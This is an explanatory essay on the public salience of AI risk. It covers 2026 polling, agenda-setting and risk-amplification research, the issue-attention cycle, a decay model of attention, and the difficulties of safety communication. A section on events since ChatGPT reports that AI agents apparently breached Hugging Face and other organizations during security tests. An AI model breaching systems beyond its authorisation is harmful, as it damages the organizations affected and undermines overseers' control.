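# Public salience of AI risk and its effect on safety communication

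## What salience is, and how salient AI risk is

The salience of an issue is how much people think about it relative to other issues. Pollsters gauge it by asking which problems matter most to the country or to a person's vote. Concern is the worry people report when asked about an issue, and it can be high even when salience is low. For example, someone may tell an interviewer that pandemics frighten her and then not think about them for a year.

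AI risk means the harms that people expect from artificial intelligence, such as lost jobs, higher electricity bills near data centers (large buildings full of the computers that run AI systems), and the possible loss of human control over very capable systems. Safety communication is the effort to inform or persuade the public about the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control. Researchers, campaigners, officials and some company executives take part.

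According to one hypothesis, safety communication changes as more people come to understand a risk. While few people know of the risk, explaining it is hard because every conversation has to start from the beginning. A clumsy early message can also leave people with a lasting misconception, and talking about a dangerous technology can draw people towards it, which is called an "attention hazard". Once some share of the population can discuss the risk competently, they explain it to others and these early problems ease. After that, each further message adds less. Discussing a risk competently means stating a claim about it correctly, giving a reason for and a reason against the claim, and correcting a common error about the risk.

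The hypothesis could be right about the early troubles but wrong about the share, because the troubles might ease gradually instead of at a particular number. It could also be wrong about later messages if people who heard of a risk long ago still lack a reason to act on it. A test has to start with how much the public cares now. In American polls from 2026, the share of people to whom AI or its data centers matter ranges from 1% to 56%.

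### Awareness, knowledge and concern

Awareness is the most basic level of salience: a person has come across the subject. In June 2026, Narrative Strategies (2026), a public-affairs firm, asked 1,033 registered voters how much they had recently seen, read or heard about several topics. On AI, 48% answered "a lot" and 36% "some". Only 36% answered "a lot" on healthcare costs and access, a long-standing issue in American politics. The firm did not use a random sample, so the exact gap is somewhat uncertain. But just 6% had come across nothing about AI, so communicators can assume that American voters have generally heard of it.

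Knowledge is harder to measure because most polls ask people to rate their own. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of adults call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. A high self-rating doesn't show that someone can discuss AI risk competently, since a person who uses a chatbot every day may feel knowledgeable and still not know why a researcher would worry about losing control of one.

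The same Gallup survey also measured concern about AI. In 2026, 39% of adults thought AI does more harm than good, 9% thought it does more good than harm, and 79% expected it to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years.

Such figures depend on the exact question more than they may seem to. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck of surveys from late 2025 and early 2026, reports that in March 2026, 52% of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, while 56% were concerned about this happening because of AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since job losses caused by AI are only some of all job losses. The difference is only four points, but the most likely explanation is that mentioning AI made some respondents more worried. Answers to two of the firm's questions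 about optimism differed more. Optimists about the future development of AI slightly outnumbered pessimists, 44% to 41%, but pessimists about its long-term impact on society outnumbered optimists, 39% to 18%.

An issue public is the minority of people who care strongly about one issue and follow it. They may decide their vote on it, and they are the most likely to argue about it with friends and family. The share of people who name the issue as the most important to them is a better estimate of this group's size than the share who are aware of it or concerned about it, though some will have named it without much thought.

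### The readings of 2026

Gallup has for decades asked Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. The published results, Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, have no category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% in August and September 2026. In the July results from Gallup (2026), it was below 0.5% in every month from January except April, when it was 1%. In a sample of a thousand people, 1% is only ten people, so these figures don't show a trend.

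AI was even less prominent in the answers to a second open question. In February, interviewers for Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked for the most important political issue right now. The results listed climate at 1% and Jeffrey Epstein at 2%. They did not list AI, so any mentions of it must have been counted in another category.

Some pollsters make people choose a fixed number of issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two. In an October NBC News poll discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. After the November 3 midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a webinar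 that AI came last of the options, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

Ratings, in which people judge one issue at a time, produce much larger numbers. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their midterm vote. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor.

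| Source | Question, in brief | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Most important problem facing the country (open answer) | US adults, September 2026 | 1% computers and technology |
| Mills, on Cygnal's poll | What drove your vote | Voters, after the November 2026 midterms | 1% AI |
| Reason, on NBC News' poll | Most important issue facing the country | Voters, October 2026 | 3% AI data centers |
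| The Argument | Your top two issues | 3,008 registered voters, May 29–June 3, 2026 | 6% AI |
| Pew Research Center | How important is each of 16 issues to your vote | Registered voters, before the 2026 midterms | 44% AI "very important" |
| Nazzaro and Frazin, on NBC News' exit poll | How big a factor in your vote for Congress | Midterm voters, November 2026 | 23% data centers "crucial", 33% "major" |

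The last row measures how important data centers were to voters, though it is easy to mistake for a finding about AI. Nazzaro and Frazin, writing about NBC's exit poll, refer only to "data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which covers the network's own exit polls, refers to "AI data centers" and reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not their most crucial issue. The word "AI" may have brought the technology to mind for some voters, but the 56% counts a voter angry about noise from a nearby site the same as one who fears that machines will take over.

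Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April about which three issues would matter most to voters. Only 6% included AI and data centers, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

### Why the formats disagree

Most of the spread comes from how many answers each person can give. Gallup's percentages for September add up to 133, so the average respondent named little more than one problem. Pew's voters could rate both AI and the economy highly. The percentages for its sixteen items add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important.

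Memory accounts for another part of the difference, because people have to think of AI unaided to name it in an open question but only have to recognize it on a list. They may also be thinking of AI and say something else. A woman who blames a data center for her electricity bill might answer "the cost of living", and a graduate who fears that software will take entry-level work might answer "jobs". Gallup would count neither answer under technology. The 1% is therefore probably a low estimate of how many people have some effect of AI at the top of their minds, although it is a fair estimate of how many would name the technology itself.

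Answers to questions about the vote also depend on the candidates. Reason notes that by November candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which made it hard for any of them to stand out by opposing the facilities. An issue can matter a good deal to people and still affect few votes if all the candidates take the same side. Cygnal's 1% and the exit poll's 56% may therefore both be accurate.

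People disagree over whether 2026 was a "data center election" largely because of these differences. Doubters cited NBC's 3%. Reason answers that nobody would have named data centers at all in 2024, and that worry about electricity prices contributes to the cost-of-living complaints that topped the same poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, called the label wish-casting. The polls support a position in between, that data centers were one consideration among several for about half of voters and the leading one for very few.

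The gap between AI's 1% and its 44% is ordinary compared with other issues. The next table compares Gallup's open-ended answers from September with Pew's ratings. Gallup surveyed adults and Pew surveyed registered voters, so small differences are not meaningful.

| Issue | Named as most important problem (Gallup) | "Very important" to vote (Pew Research Center) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 3% | 68% |
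| Education | 1% | 62% |
| Immigration | 10% | 59% |
| Crime | 1% | 52% |
| Abortion | 1% | 46% |
| Guns | under 0.5% | 45% |
| AI (at Gallup, computers and technology) | 1% | 44% |
| Environment and climate | 1% | 41% |

Like crime, abortion, guns and the climate, AI is an issue that many people call very important when a pollster names it but almost nobody brings up unprompted. The table also shows a weakness of ratings. Education rates slightly higher than immigration in Pew's column, yet Americans named immigration about ten times as often when they had to come up with a problem themselves.

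Differences between polling firms cannot be the main cause, because the same gap appears in Gallup's own polls. In October, Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters to rate 11 issues, and the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Half of voters called healthcare extremely important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, and 29% said the same of climate change, the lowest share for any of the 11 issues. When Gallup asked its open question a month earlier, 3% named healthcare and 1% named the environment.

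Of the three formats, the open question comes nearest to salience as defined above, since it records what is already on people's minds. But it is too coarse to be very useful near zero. The true share of people who name an issue could double from three in a thousand to six, and Gallup's published figure would barely change. A top-two or top-three question detects changes at that level better and still forces people to leave some issues out. Forecasters have used the open question anyway. A Metaculus question from a 2025 survey on AI progress covered what percentage of Americans would identify "computers/technology advancement" as the country's top problem, and the site's users estimated 1.15%.

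### Crowding, and the view from other countries

Because salience is relative, the share of respondents who name AI as the country's main problem depends on what else is going on. In 2026, Americans also faced a war and rising fuel prices, and in September 30% of respondents named the government as the main problem. An issue's share could fall in such a year even if nobody had become less worried about it.

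The issues competing for public attention differ from country to country. For Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), interviewers asked people in 107 countries and areas an open question. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) gives the sample as about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each country, interviewed between March and October 2025. The economy came first worldwide. Politics came first in the United States and only eight other countries. Taiwan, which is under pressure from China, was the only place where a significantly larger share named politics than in the United States. Gallup's headline list of top priorities covers the economy, work, governance and safety, but not technology.

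This is weak evidence about AI in any one country, because a worldwide ranking can hide a country where the subject is prominent. Comparing other countries with the American 1% would require national figures for AI, such as Taiwan's or Germany's. The fieldwork also ended in October 2025, before American opinion turned sharply against data centers. The study does support the more general point that where prices, wages or a threatening neighboring country preoccupy people, a technological risk has to displace those concerns to become a top answer to an open-ended question, however worried people are about it.

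### Concern and salience move separately

The clearest evidence that worry does not make an issue salient comes from The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters, which measured both in the same people. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but did not place AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. Roughly one in fourteen voters who consider extinction likely therefore ranks AI that highly, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters. Rounding makes these fractions rough, but the difference is small, and believing that AI will probably kill everyone appears to have almost no bearing on whether a voter treats it as a priority.

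Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggested that the danger stays theoretical for people as long as they see no effect in their own lives. Another possibility is that the 27% do not mean it, since answering "likely" in a survey commits them to nothing and some may have been expressing a general dislike of the technology. Polling on other issues fits Jain and Yank-Jacobs's explanation. In an October poll that Rowland (2026) describes in *Poll*, voters picked their top three issues from a list of 21. Of these voters, 46% picked inflation and 13% picked the national debt and government spending, in a year when the federal government ran a $2 trillion deficit. The low figure for the debt does not prove that voters think it harmless. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, explained that everyone feels prices, while the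 debt is abstract and absent from daily life.

The measures also diverge over time. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, about where it began. Over the last year of that period, AI gained political importance. Blue Rose Research ranked it only 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, but its importance had risen more over the previous year than that of any other issue on the list. An issue near the bottom has more room to climb than the cost of living does, and the rise doesn't mean that AI was about to overtake healthcare, but it does suggest that more people were starting to see AI as a political issue at all.

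People planning safety communication will reach different conclusions depending on which measure they use. By awareness, the early stage of the hypothesis is over in the United States, and by concern it may have been over by 2023, but by the open question it has hardly ended. Many people are already worried, so instead of trying to worry them, a campaign may need to give them a reason to think about the subject when they aren't being polled.

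### Jobs, data centers and loss of control

"AI" in a poll covers several risks, and jobs draw the widest concern. In Blue Rose Research's March survey, 79% were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI, and as many were concerned that young people will find fewer openings. Fewer (72%) were concerned about lower wages "for people like you", and 56% about someone in their own family losing a job within a year. People were more concerned about the threat to society than to themselves, which may help explain why so few raise it unprompted. The share naming unemployment or jobs, whatever the cause, in response to Gallup's open-ended question never rose above 3% between March and September 2026.

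Data centers are by far the most salient part of the subject. They occupy a specific place, make noise and affect electricity bills. According to Pew Research Center, 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building them nearby, and 8% like such leaders. Distrust of AI may explain only part of this opposition. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes its authors' August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed a data center in their community. When respondents gave their reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life and 10% utility costs, while only 13% voiced distrust of AI or its industry.

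Several people close to the campaigns think opposition to data centers reflects more than that. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent both voters' fear of being replaced by AI and rising energy prices. Mills reports that participants in Buchanan's focus groups spoke of "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and that some wondered whether the sites would be used to spy on them. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, found that voters were angry at a world spinning out of their control, and that no single complaint about AI was central to their anger. These impressions come from people with causes or clients, but they agree with one another, and a survey respondent who writes "water" may have other concerns too. Still, opposing a data center does not show that a person has heard any argument about advanced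 AI, let alone that they could repeat it.

The gap between worry and attention is widest for loss of control. In Blue Rose Research's poll, 69% of respondents thought AI would be mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans, while 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial. Fewer people, 27% in The Argument's poll, thought extinction was likely. None of the polls in the first table measures the salience of this risk separately, but The Argument's figures allow an estimate. Of the 6% of voters who put AI among their top two issues, about two-thirds (4% of all voters) did not think extinction was likely, so most of the 6% care about AI for some other reason. The remaining 2% of voters are the closest these data come to showing an issue public for loss of control, and even some of them may have been thinking of their jobs when they chose AI.

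## How public attention to a risk grows and fades

People can be worried about a risk for years without thinking about it, so something else has to bring it to mind. Researchers describe a rough sequence in which journalists cover an event or a prominent person's statement, people talk about the coverage, politicians respond, and then attention moves elsewhere. The sequence can stop at any step or loop back, as when a politician's response becomes the next day's news.

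Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. Floods and industrial accidents are typical examples, but campaigners sometimes create their own. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how Insulate Britain, a protest group, blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, but researchers at Social Change Lab credit the protests with drawing much more attention to insulation. More moderate groups then made progress on policy.

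### How news coverage sets priorities

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. It differs from persuasion because coverage can make people think about an issue without changing their opinion of it.

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw studied whether news coverage influenced which issues voters considered important during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not fully committed to a candidate, to name the main issues, regardless of what politicians were talking about. They also sorted the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts into 15 categories, and compared how much the news and the voters emphasized each main issue. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.967 for prominent news items and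 0.979 for minor ones.

Those correlations measure the agreement between two short lists of issues, so they can't establish whether any individual voter took her priorities from the news. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations do not prove agenda-setting. They thought it unlikely that the news was following the voters, since five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill. But real events could have driven both the coverage and the voters' priorities. The study did weaken one rival explanation, that voters pay attention mainly to news about their own side. For the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate, priorities matched the news as a whole more closely than news about their preferred party in 18 of 24 comparisons.

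In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) altered news broadcasts to test whether coverage of a problem causes viewers to consider it more important. They paid residents of the New Haven area $20 each to join what they described as a study of how people evaluate news programs. On the first day, participants rated the importance of several national problems. On each of the next four days, they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news, but the researchers had cut some stories and inserted others from an archive so that most groups saw repeated coverage of one problem. Participants rated the problems again a day after the last broadcast.

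| Problem with added coverage | Viewers | Added coverage | Change in its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak US defenses, November 1980 | 13 | 18 minutes | sixth to second |
| Weak US defenses, February 1981 | 15 | 17 minutes | sixth to fourth |
| Pollution, February 1981 | 14 | 15 minutes | fifth to second |
| Inflation, February 1981 | 15 | 21 minutes | no effect on importance |

The ranks of defense and pollution did not change in the comparison groups. Inflation received the most airtime, but its perceived importance did not rise, probably because viewers had already rated it 18.5 out of 20 before the experiment. AI starts out low in perceived importance, and these results suggest that a modest amount of coverage could raise it.

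The experiments involved only 72 people, though, and outside a laboratory other issues also get coverage. The final questionnaire came too soon to show how long the change lasted. Iyengar and colleagues cite longer-term research by MacKuen, in which public concern about civil rights, Vietnam, crime and inflation followed the rise and fall of national coverage over two decades.

One explanation for the effect, from Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Agenda Setting Theory*, is that people asked to name the country's most important problem usually give the news issue that comes to mind first. It takes a very large number of messages to make an issue come to mind first, so one striking article about AI would do little to change Gallup's 1% figure.

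### Where coverage comes from

Research on climate change gives some idea of what causes media coverage of a risk. *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2013. It examined five possible influences on that concern: extreme weather, access to scientific information, media coverage, campaigning for and against action, and elite cues, which are the signals that politicians and other prominent people give about an issue. It used path analysis, which separates a factor's direct effect from its effect through other factors.

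Researchers found that media coverage had an important influence on public concern, but was largely a product of elite cues and the economy. Both also affected concern, as did campaigning and the weather. Giving the public scientific information had no effect.

The finding about weather is shaky. *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, an earlier analysis by Brulle, Carmichael and J. Craig Jenkins that stopped at 2010, found that extreme weather had no effect. Its other results were much the same, with elite cues and the economy having the largest effects and scientific information a minimal one. Both studies fit many factors to a few dozen quarters of data. The direction of cause is uncertain, since politicians may take up a subject because voters already care about it. The studies also measured concern, which is only indirect evidence of salience.

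Still, the results suggest that publishing good explanations of a risk may not be enough to raise its profile. In a brief on the earlier study, Brulle and Jenkins concluded that education alone was unlikely to raise public concern and that communicators needed to connect it to a political strategy. If the same is true of AI, a technical report will matter to the public mostly when a senator, a chief executive or a protest movement takes it up.

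### How a risk changes as people pass it on

People also hear about risks from each other, and the message can change along the way. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues wanted to explain why a danger that experts consider minor sometimes causes great alarm. They compared society to a stereo receiver, which can make a signal louder or quieter. Scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and circles of friends all act as "amplification stations". Each picks out part of the information, interprets it through its own values, and passes on a new version.

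Kasperson and colleagues list four features of information that can increase public concern about a risk. Heavy coverage can do this whatever its content, partly because it reminds people of earlier accidents. Dramatic reports and words with frightening associations can also raise concern, as can open disagreement between experts, because people conclude that nobody really understands the hazard. Experts who honestly debate how dangerous AI is may therefore alarm people who already fear it, even if half of those experts are reassuring.

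The response also depends on what people think an event reveals about future danger, which is called its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little public concern beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory can cause much more concern, since people may take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control. Events other than accidents can also be signals, as when a company official resigns on grounds of conscience and the public may infer that managers are hiding something.

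The effects can then spread well beyond the original source. In the 1980s, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including the French version, then fell by more than 25%. An incident at one AI company could hurt its competitors in the same way.

The social amplification framework is loose as a theory. Kasperson and colleagues also describe the opposite process, in which society pays too little attention to a danger such as smoking or indoor radon, so almost any public reaction can fit the framework after the fact. They presented it as a starting point for research. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, offers more definite support. Amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic impacts, and its effects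 depended systematically on the characteristics of the risk.

Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling amplified the risk. Safety communication may therefore not get easier once people explain the risk to one another, because a person can pass on the alarm without the reasons for it.

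### Political response

Politicians have a reason to follow the news agenda even when coverage changes nobody's opinion. Iyengar and colleagues found that viewers judging the president's performance gave more weight to problems that were prominent in the news, an effect the researchers call priming. A president with a poor record on a subject therefore does better when the news is about something else.

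Policy rarely changes at the same pace as public attention. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes abruptly, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. In calm periods, a small circle of officials, legislators and interest groups manages an issue and ignores information that doesn't fit its view. The people who ran pesticide policy, for example, once cared about raising farm production and treated environmental harm as irrelevant. Competing views survive outside the circle. When attention rises, one of them can spread quickly, outsiders join the argument, and the old arrangement may collapse.

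On this account, years of campaigning with no visible result don't show whether a campaign has failed or is about to succeed, and the theory gives no way to predict when a sudden change will come.

### Why attention fades

The best-known account of decline is by Anthony Downs, an economist. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" that has more to do with public interest and boredom than with changes in the problems themselves. The cycle has five stages:

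1. Before the public notices, the problem exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed.
2. A dramatic event or series of events makes the public alarmed too, and also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realize that a solution would cost a lot and require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the current arrangement.
4. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and some get bored. By then another issue is usually in its second stage.
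5. The problem enters a long twilight in which interest sometimes returns briefly.

The last stage differs from the first because the agencies and programs that governments set up when interest was highest usually survive. Downs therefore expected a problem that has been through the cycle to receive more attention on average than one the public has not yet discovered.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this against 2,071 changes in the organization of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Activity in almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they compared activity before and after the peak, it averaged 66% higher afterwards. Welfare, for example, had 11, 10 and 7 changes in the 1930s, 1940s and 1950s, then 35 in the 1960s and 25 from 1970 to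 mid-1982. But an agency may be reorganized for years after the public has lost interest, so the study supports Downs's claim about institutions better than his claim about attention.

Attention sometimes follows the pattern Downs described. In an interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), Brulle said that news coverage of climate change peaked in 2007 and 2008 and had fallen back to about its 2002 level by 2012. Environmental issues in general fit the pattern less well, even though Downs built his article around them. According to a column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, media excitement about the environment lasted almost a decade after the first Earth Day in 1970. Because the stages of the cycle can last for months or for ten years, it is hard to use for prediction.

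Downs limited his claim to problems with three traits. They directly harm only a minority, usually less than 15% of the population. They result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves, so coverage fades when the dramatic events stop.

Other news also pushes issues off the agenda. Nisbet's (2006) model of how media attention develops includes competition from other issues, along with lobbying by interested groups and journalists' need for a story to tell. In 1992, the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu treated the agenda as a zero-sum game, in which one issue can gain attention only if others lose it. This is probably too strict, because attention to one issue can also increase attention to another. Downs noted that parts of an old problem may become attached to whatever dominates the news later, as AI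 has become attached to the cost of living through electricity bills.

### A simple model of attention

A small model makes it easier to see why the timing of events matters. Let A(t) be the amount of attention a risk receives in week t, r the share of it that carries over into the next week, and e(t) the new attention that events and coverage add. Then

A(t+1) = rA(t) + e(t)

As an illustration, if r is 0.8, a fifth of the remaining attention disappears each week. An event that creates 100 units of attention leaves 80 after one week, 64 after two and 51 after three, so attention halves in about three weeks. About 11 units are left after ten weeks, and almost none after half a year.

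If e is instead the same every week, attention rises until the weekly loss equals the weekly gain. At that point A = 0.8A + e, so A = 5e. Twenty units of new attention a week will therefore eventually keep attention at 100, the level the single event produced for one week. Routine coverage of layoffs or data centers could raise the salience of AI more than a famous open letter.

The next table shows what happens when events of 100 units recur at regular intervals for a long time.

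| Weeks between events | Attention left from earlier events | Attention after a new event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 178 | 278 |
| 4 | 69 | 169 |
| 12 | 7 | 107 |
| 26 | less than 1 | 100 |

Public attention hardly accumulates across events that are three months or more apart. When events occur every two weeks, most of the attention at any moment is left over from earlier ones.

Bunching events together raises the peak of attention but not the total. Each event contributes 500 units over its whole life (100 + 80 + 64 and so on), however close it is to the next. Six events two weeks apart peak at 259 units, while the same six events nine weeks apart peak at 116. The higher peak matters if some things happen only when attention is high, as in Baumgartner and Jones's account of policy. If the effect of attention is proportional to its amount, for instance because people slowly learn about a risk,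 spacing makes no difference.

The results also depend on r. If people keep half of their attention each week, attention halves in one week and settles at 2e under a steady inflow. If they keep nine-tenths, it takes about six and a half weeks to halve and settles at 10e. The model leaves out competition from other news, such as a war, which would lower r or e. It also has no ceiling like the one inflation hit in the New Haven experiment, and it treats the tenth similar event as just as newsworthy as the first. It can represent Downs's lasting institutions as a permanent increase in e, because an agency that publishes reports or a newspaper with a reporter assigned to the subject keeps producing news after the first wave is over.

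### Attention to AI risk since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced many people to modern AI, in November 2022. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing the largest AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Noah Wilson, who advocates public outreach about AI risk, credits the statement's well-known signatories and wide coverage with making the subject prominent.

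Even in 2023, 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI risks, according to a survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities that Wilson cites. In the same survey, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The affair had many features of a focusing event for AI safety, but by Wilson's account the press mainly covered it as a leadership battle. Wilson wrote in 2025 that existential risk had mostly dropped out of major media conversations. Two big AI stories from early that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek's new model and the American data center project Stargate, had brought little coverage of safety.

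Wilson's account of a lull is an advocate's impression, and he gives no article counts to support it. Gallup's measure of concern dipped between 2023 and 2025, which is consistent with his account. British opinion did not follow the same pattern. Transformer reports that 72% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

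The lull was also limited to talk about catastrophe, since AI as a whole never left the news. Blue Rose Research measured a rise in AI's political importance in early 2026, months before that summer's incidents. The firm's survey cannot show what caused the rise, but steady news about jobs, electricity and construction sites is a more likely cause than a single shock.

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in to its systems. OpenAI later found that its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably caused the break-in during a security test. On July 30, Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the Hugging Face break-in on August 26. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,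 published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

If each of these four developments had created 100 units of attention, the total in the model would be about 207 after Amodei's essay. The two open letters of 2023 were about ten weeks apart, so the same calculation gives only 111 after the second. The events were not equally newsworthy, but their spacing alone would have made attention nearly twice as high in the later wave.

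Answers to Gallup's open question showed little sign of such a wave, with the technology category rising only slightly, to 1%. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, and 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News. Concern was high, but a single survey cannot show whether the incidents raised it.

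### How well the theories fit

Agenda-setting explains the public response to Altman's dismissal better than the response to the incidents of summer 2026. Heavy coverage in 2023 drew attention to OpenAI's internal politics but little to safety, because few of the stories were about it. The 2026 incidents were much more literally about loss of control, and the New Haven experiments suggest they should have raised AI on people's lists of important problems. Yet Gallup's figure barely changed. The obvious explanation is competition from the war, fuel prices and the election campaign, though Gallup's open-ended question could also have missed a real increase.

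Downs's early stages match the first wave fairly well. Alarm in 2023 led quickly to action, including an executive order from President Biden in October and a British institute for testing AI models. The drawbacks of acting then became more prominent. Donald Trump rescinded the order after he returned to office, and Boston 25 News reports that he opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. The British institute survived, as Downs would have expected.

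Downs's account fits the later course of attention to AI risk less well. He thought conditions are usually far worse before the public discovers a problem than afterwards, but AI systems have become more capable since 2023 and could now do more damage. AI also doesn't meet his third condition, that the problem has lost any exciting qualities, because companies keep releasing new systems and some of those systems have broken into other people's computers. These events make news, so AI risk may not stay in the twilight stage for long.

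The break-ins are close to a textbook case for social amplification because they did limited physical harm, involved an unfamiliar technology, and strongly suggested that worse would follow. They had a large effect on people near the industry, where even company leaders asked for a slower pace. The evidence for amplification among the general public is much weaker. Hardly anyone outside the affected organizations had direct experience to talk about, and prominent people disagreed publicly about what should happen next. Carmichael and Brulle's work suggests watching these elite cues more closely than the incidents themselves. In September 2026 the cues conflicted, as the heads of AI companies asked for restraint and the president refused it.

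## The problems of raising a risk that few people know

Many people who worked on AI safety avoided publicity long before company leaders asked for restraint in public. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they preferred to deal directly with researchers, executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that wide attention could start a race to build very capable systems.

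Racing was only one reason for caution. A warning about a little-known risk can sound absurd, lose its supporting reasons as people repeat it, or leave people with a false picture that later facts don't correct. It can also come so early that the public has stopped listening by the time the danger arrives, or take attention from harms that are already happening. These problems have different causes, so wider awareness could solve some but not others.

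### Dismissal as fringe

People often judge an unfamiliar claim by who makes it. If everyone who talks about a risk seems eccentric, a busy listener will dismiss it without looking at the argument. According to *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), serious academics avoid some topics that attract cranks, to protect their reputations. Cranks become a larger share of the field, which gives other academics more reason to stay away. Bostrom adds that researchers who do enter such a field may use needlessly heavy mathematics or expensive equipment because cranks find these hard to imitate.

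Some people still dismissed AI risk after it had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. *Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and a *Washington Post* article a week later that traced the idea to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". Critics in the article said claims about the risk sounded more like religion than research.

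Official attention therefore did not end the dismissal, but wide awareness should weaken it. People risk less by mentioning a strange idea when their listeners know that respected people take it seriously. By 2026, enough American voters thought extinction likely that someone who raised the possibility in conversation was not alone. The idea could be well known and still be wrong, and some listeners will know it only as something that cranks believe.

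### Distortion in retelling

People who promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, developed the fidelity model of spreading ideas. It ranks ways of communicating by how much of the original idea they preserve. The four factors are how many ideas the speaker can cover, how deeply, whether the setting makes it easy for people to change their minds, and whether the speaker gets enough feedback to notice misunderstandings. A long private conversation does well on all four, while a heated political argument on Twitter does badly on them all.

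The movement had learned this from its own publicity. "Earning to give" means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The full argument covers who would otherwise take the job and what skills a person would gain in it, but headline writers reduced it to advice to join Wall Street. Some promoters concluded that the mass media would reach many more people, but with a somewhat distorted version of their idea.

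Content can disappear quickly as people retell it. If each retelling keeps 80% of the content, the share left after n retellings is 0.8ⁿ, which is 64% after two, 51% after three and 41% after four. If each retelling kept 95%, 81% would be left after four.

Retelling damages arguments more than it damages lists of facts, because an argument's parts depend on each other. Suppose a warning consists of a claim, a reason and a qualification, and each part has an independent 80% chance of surviving each retelling. Someone who hears the warning after four retellings then has only a 7% chance of getting all three parts.

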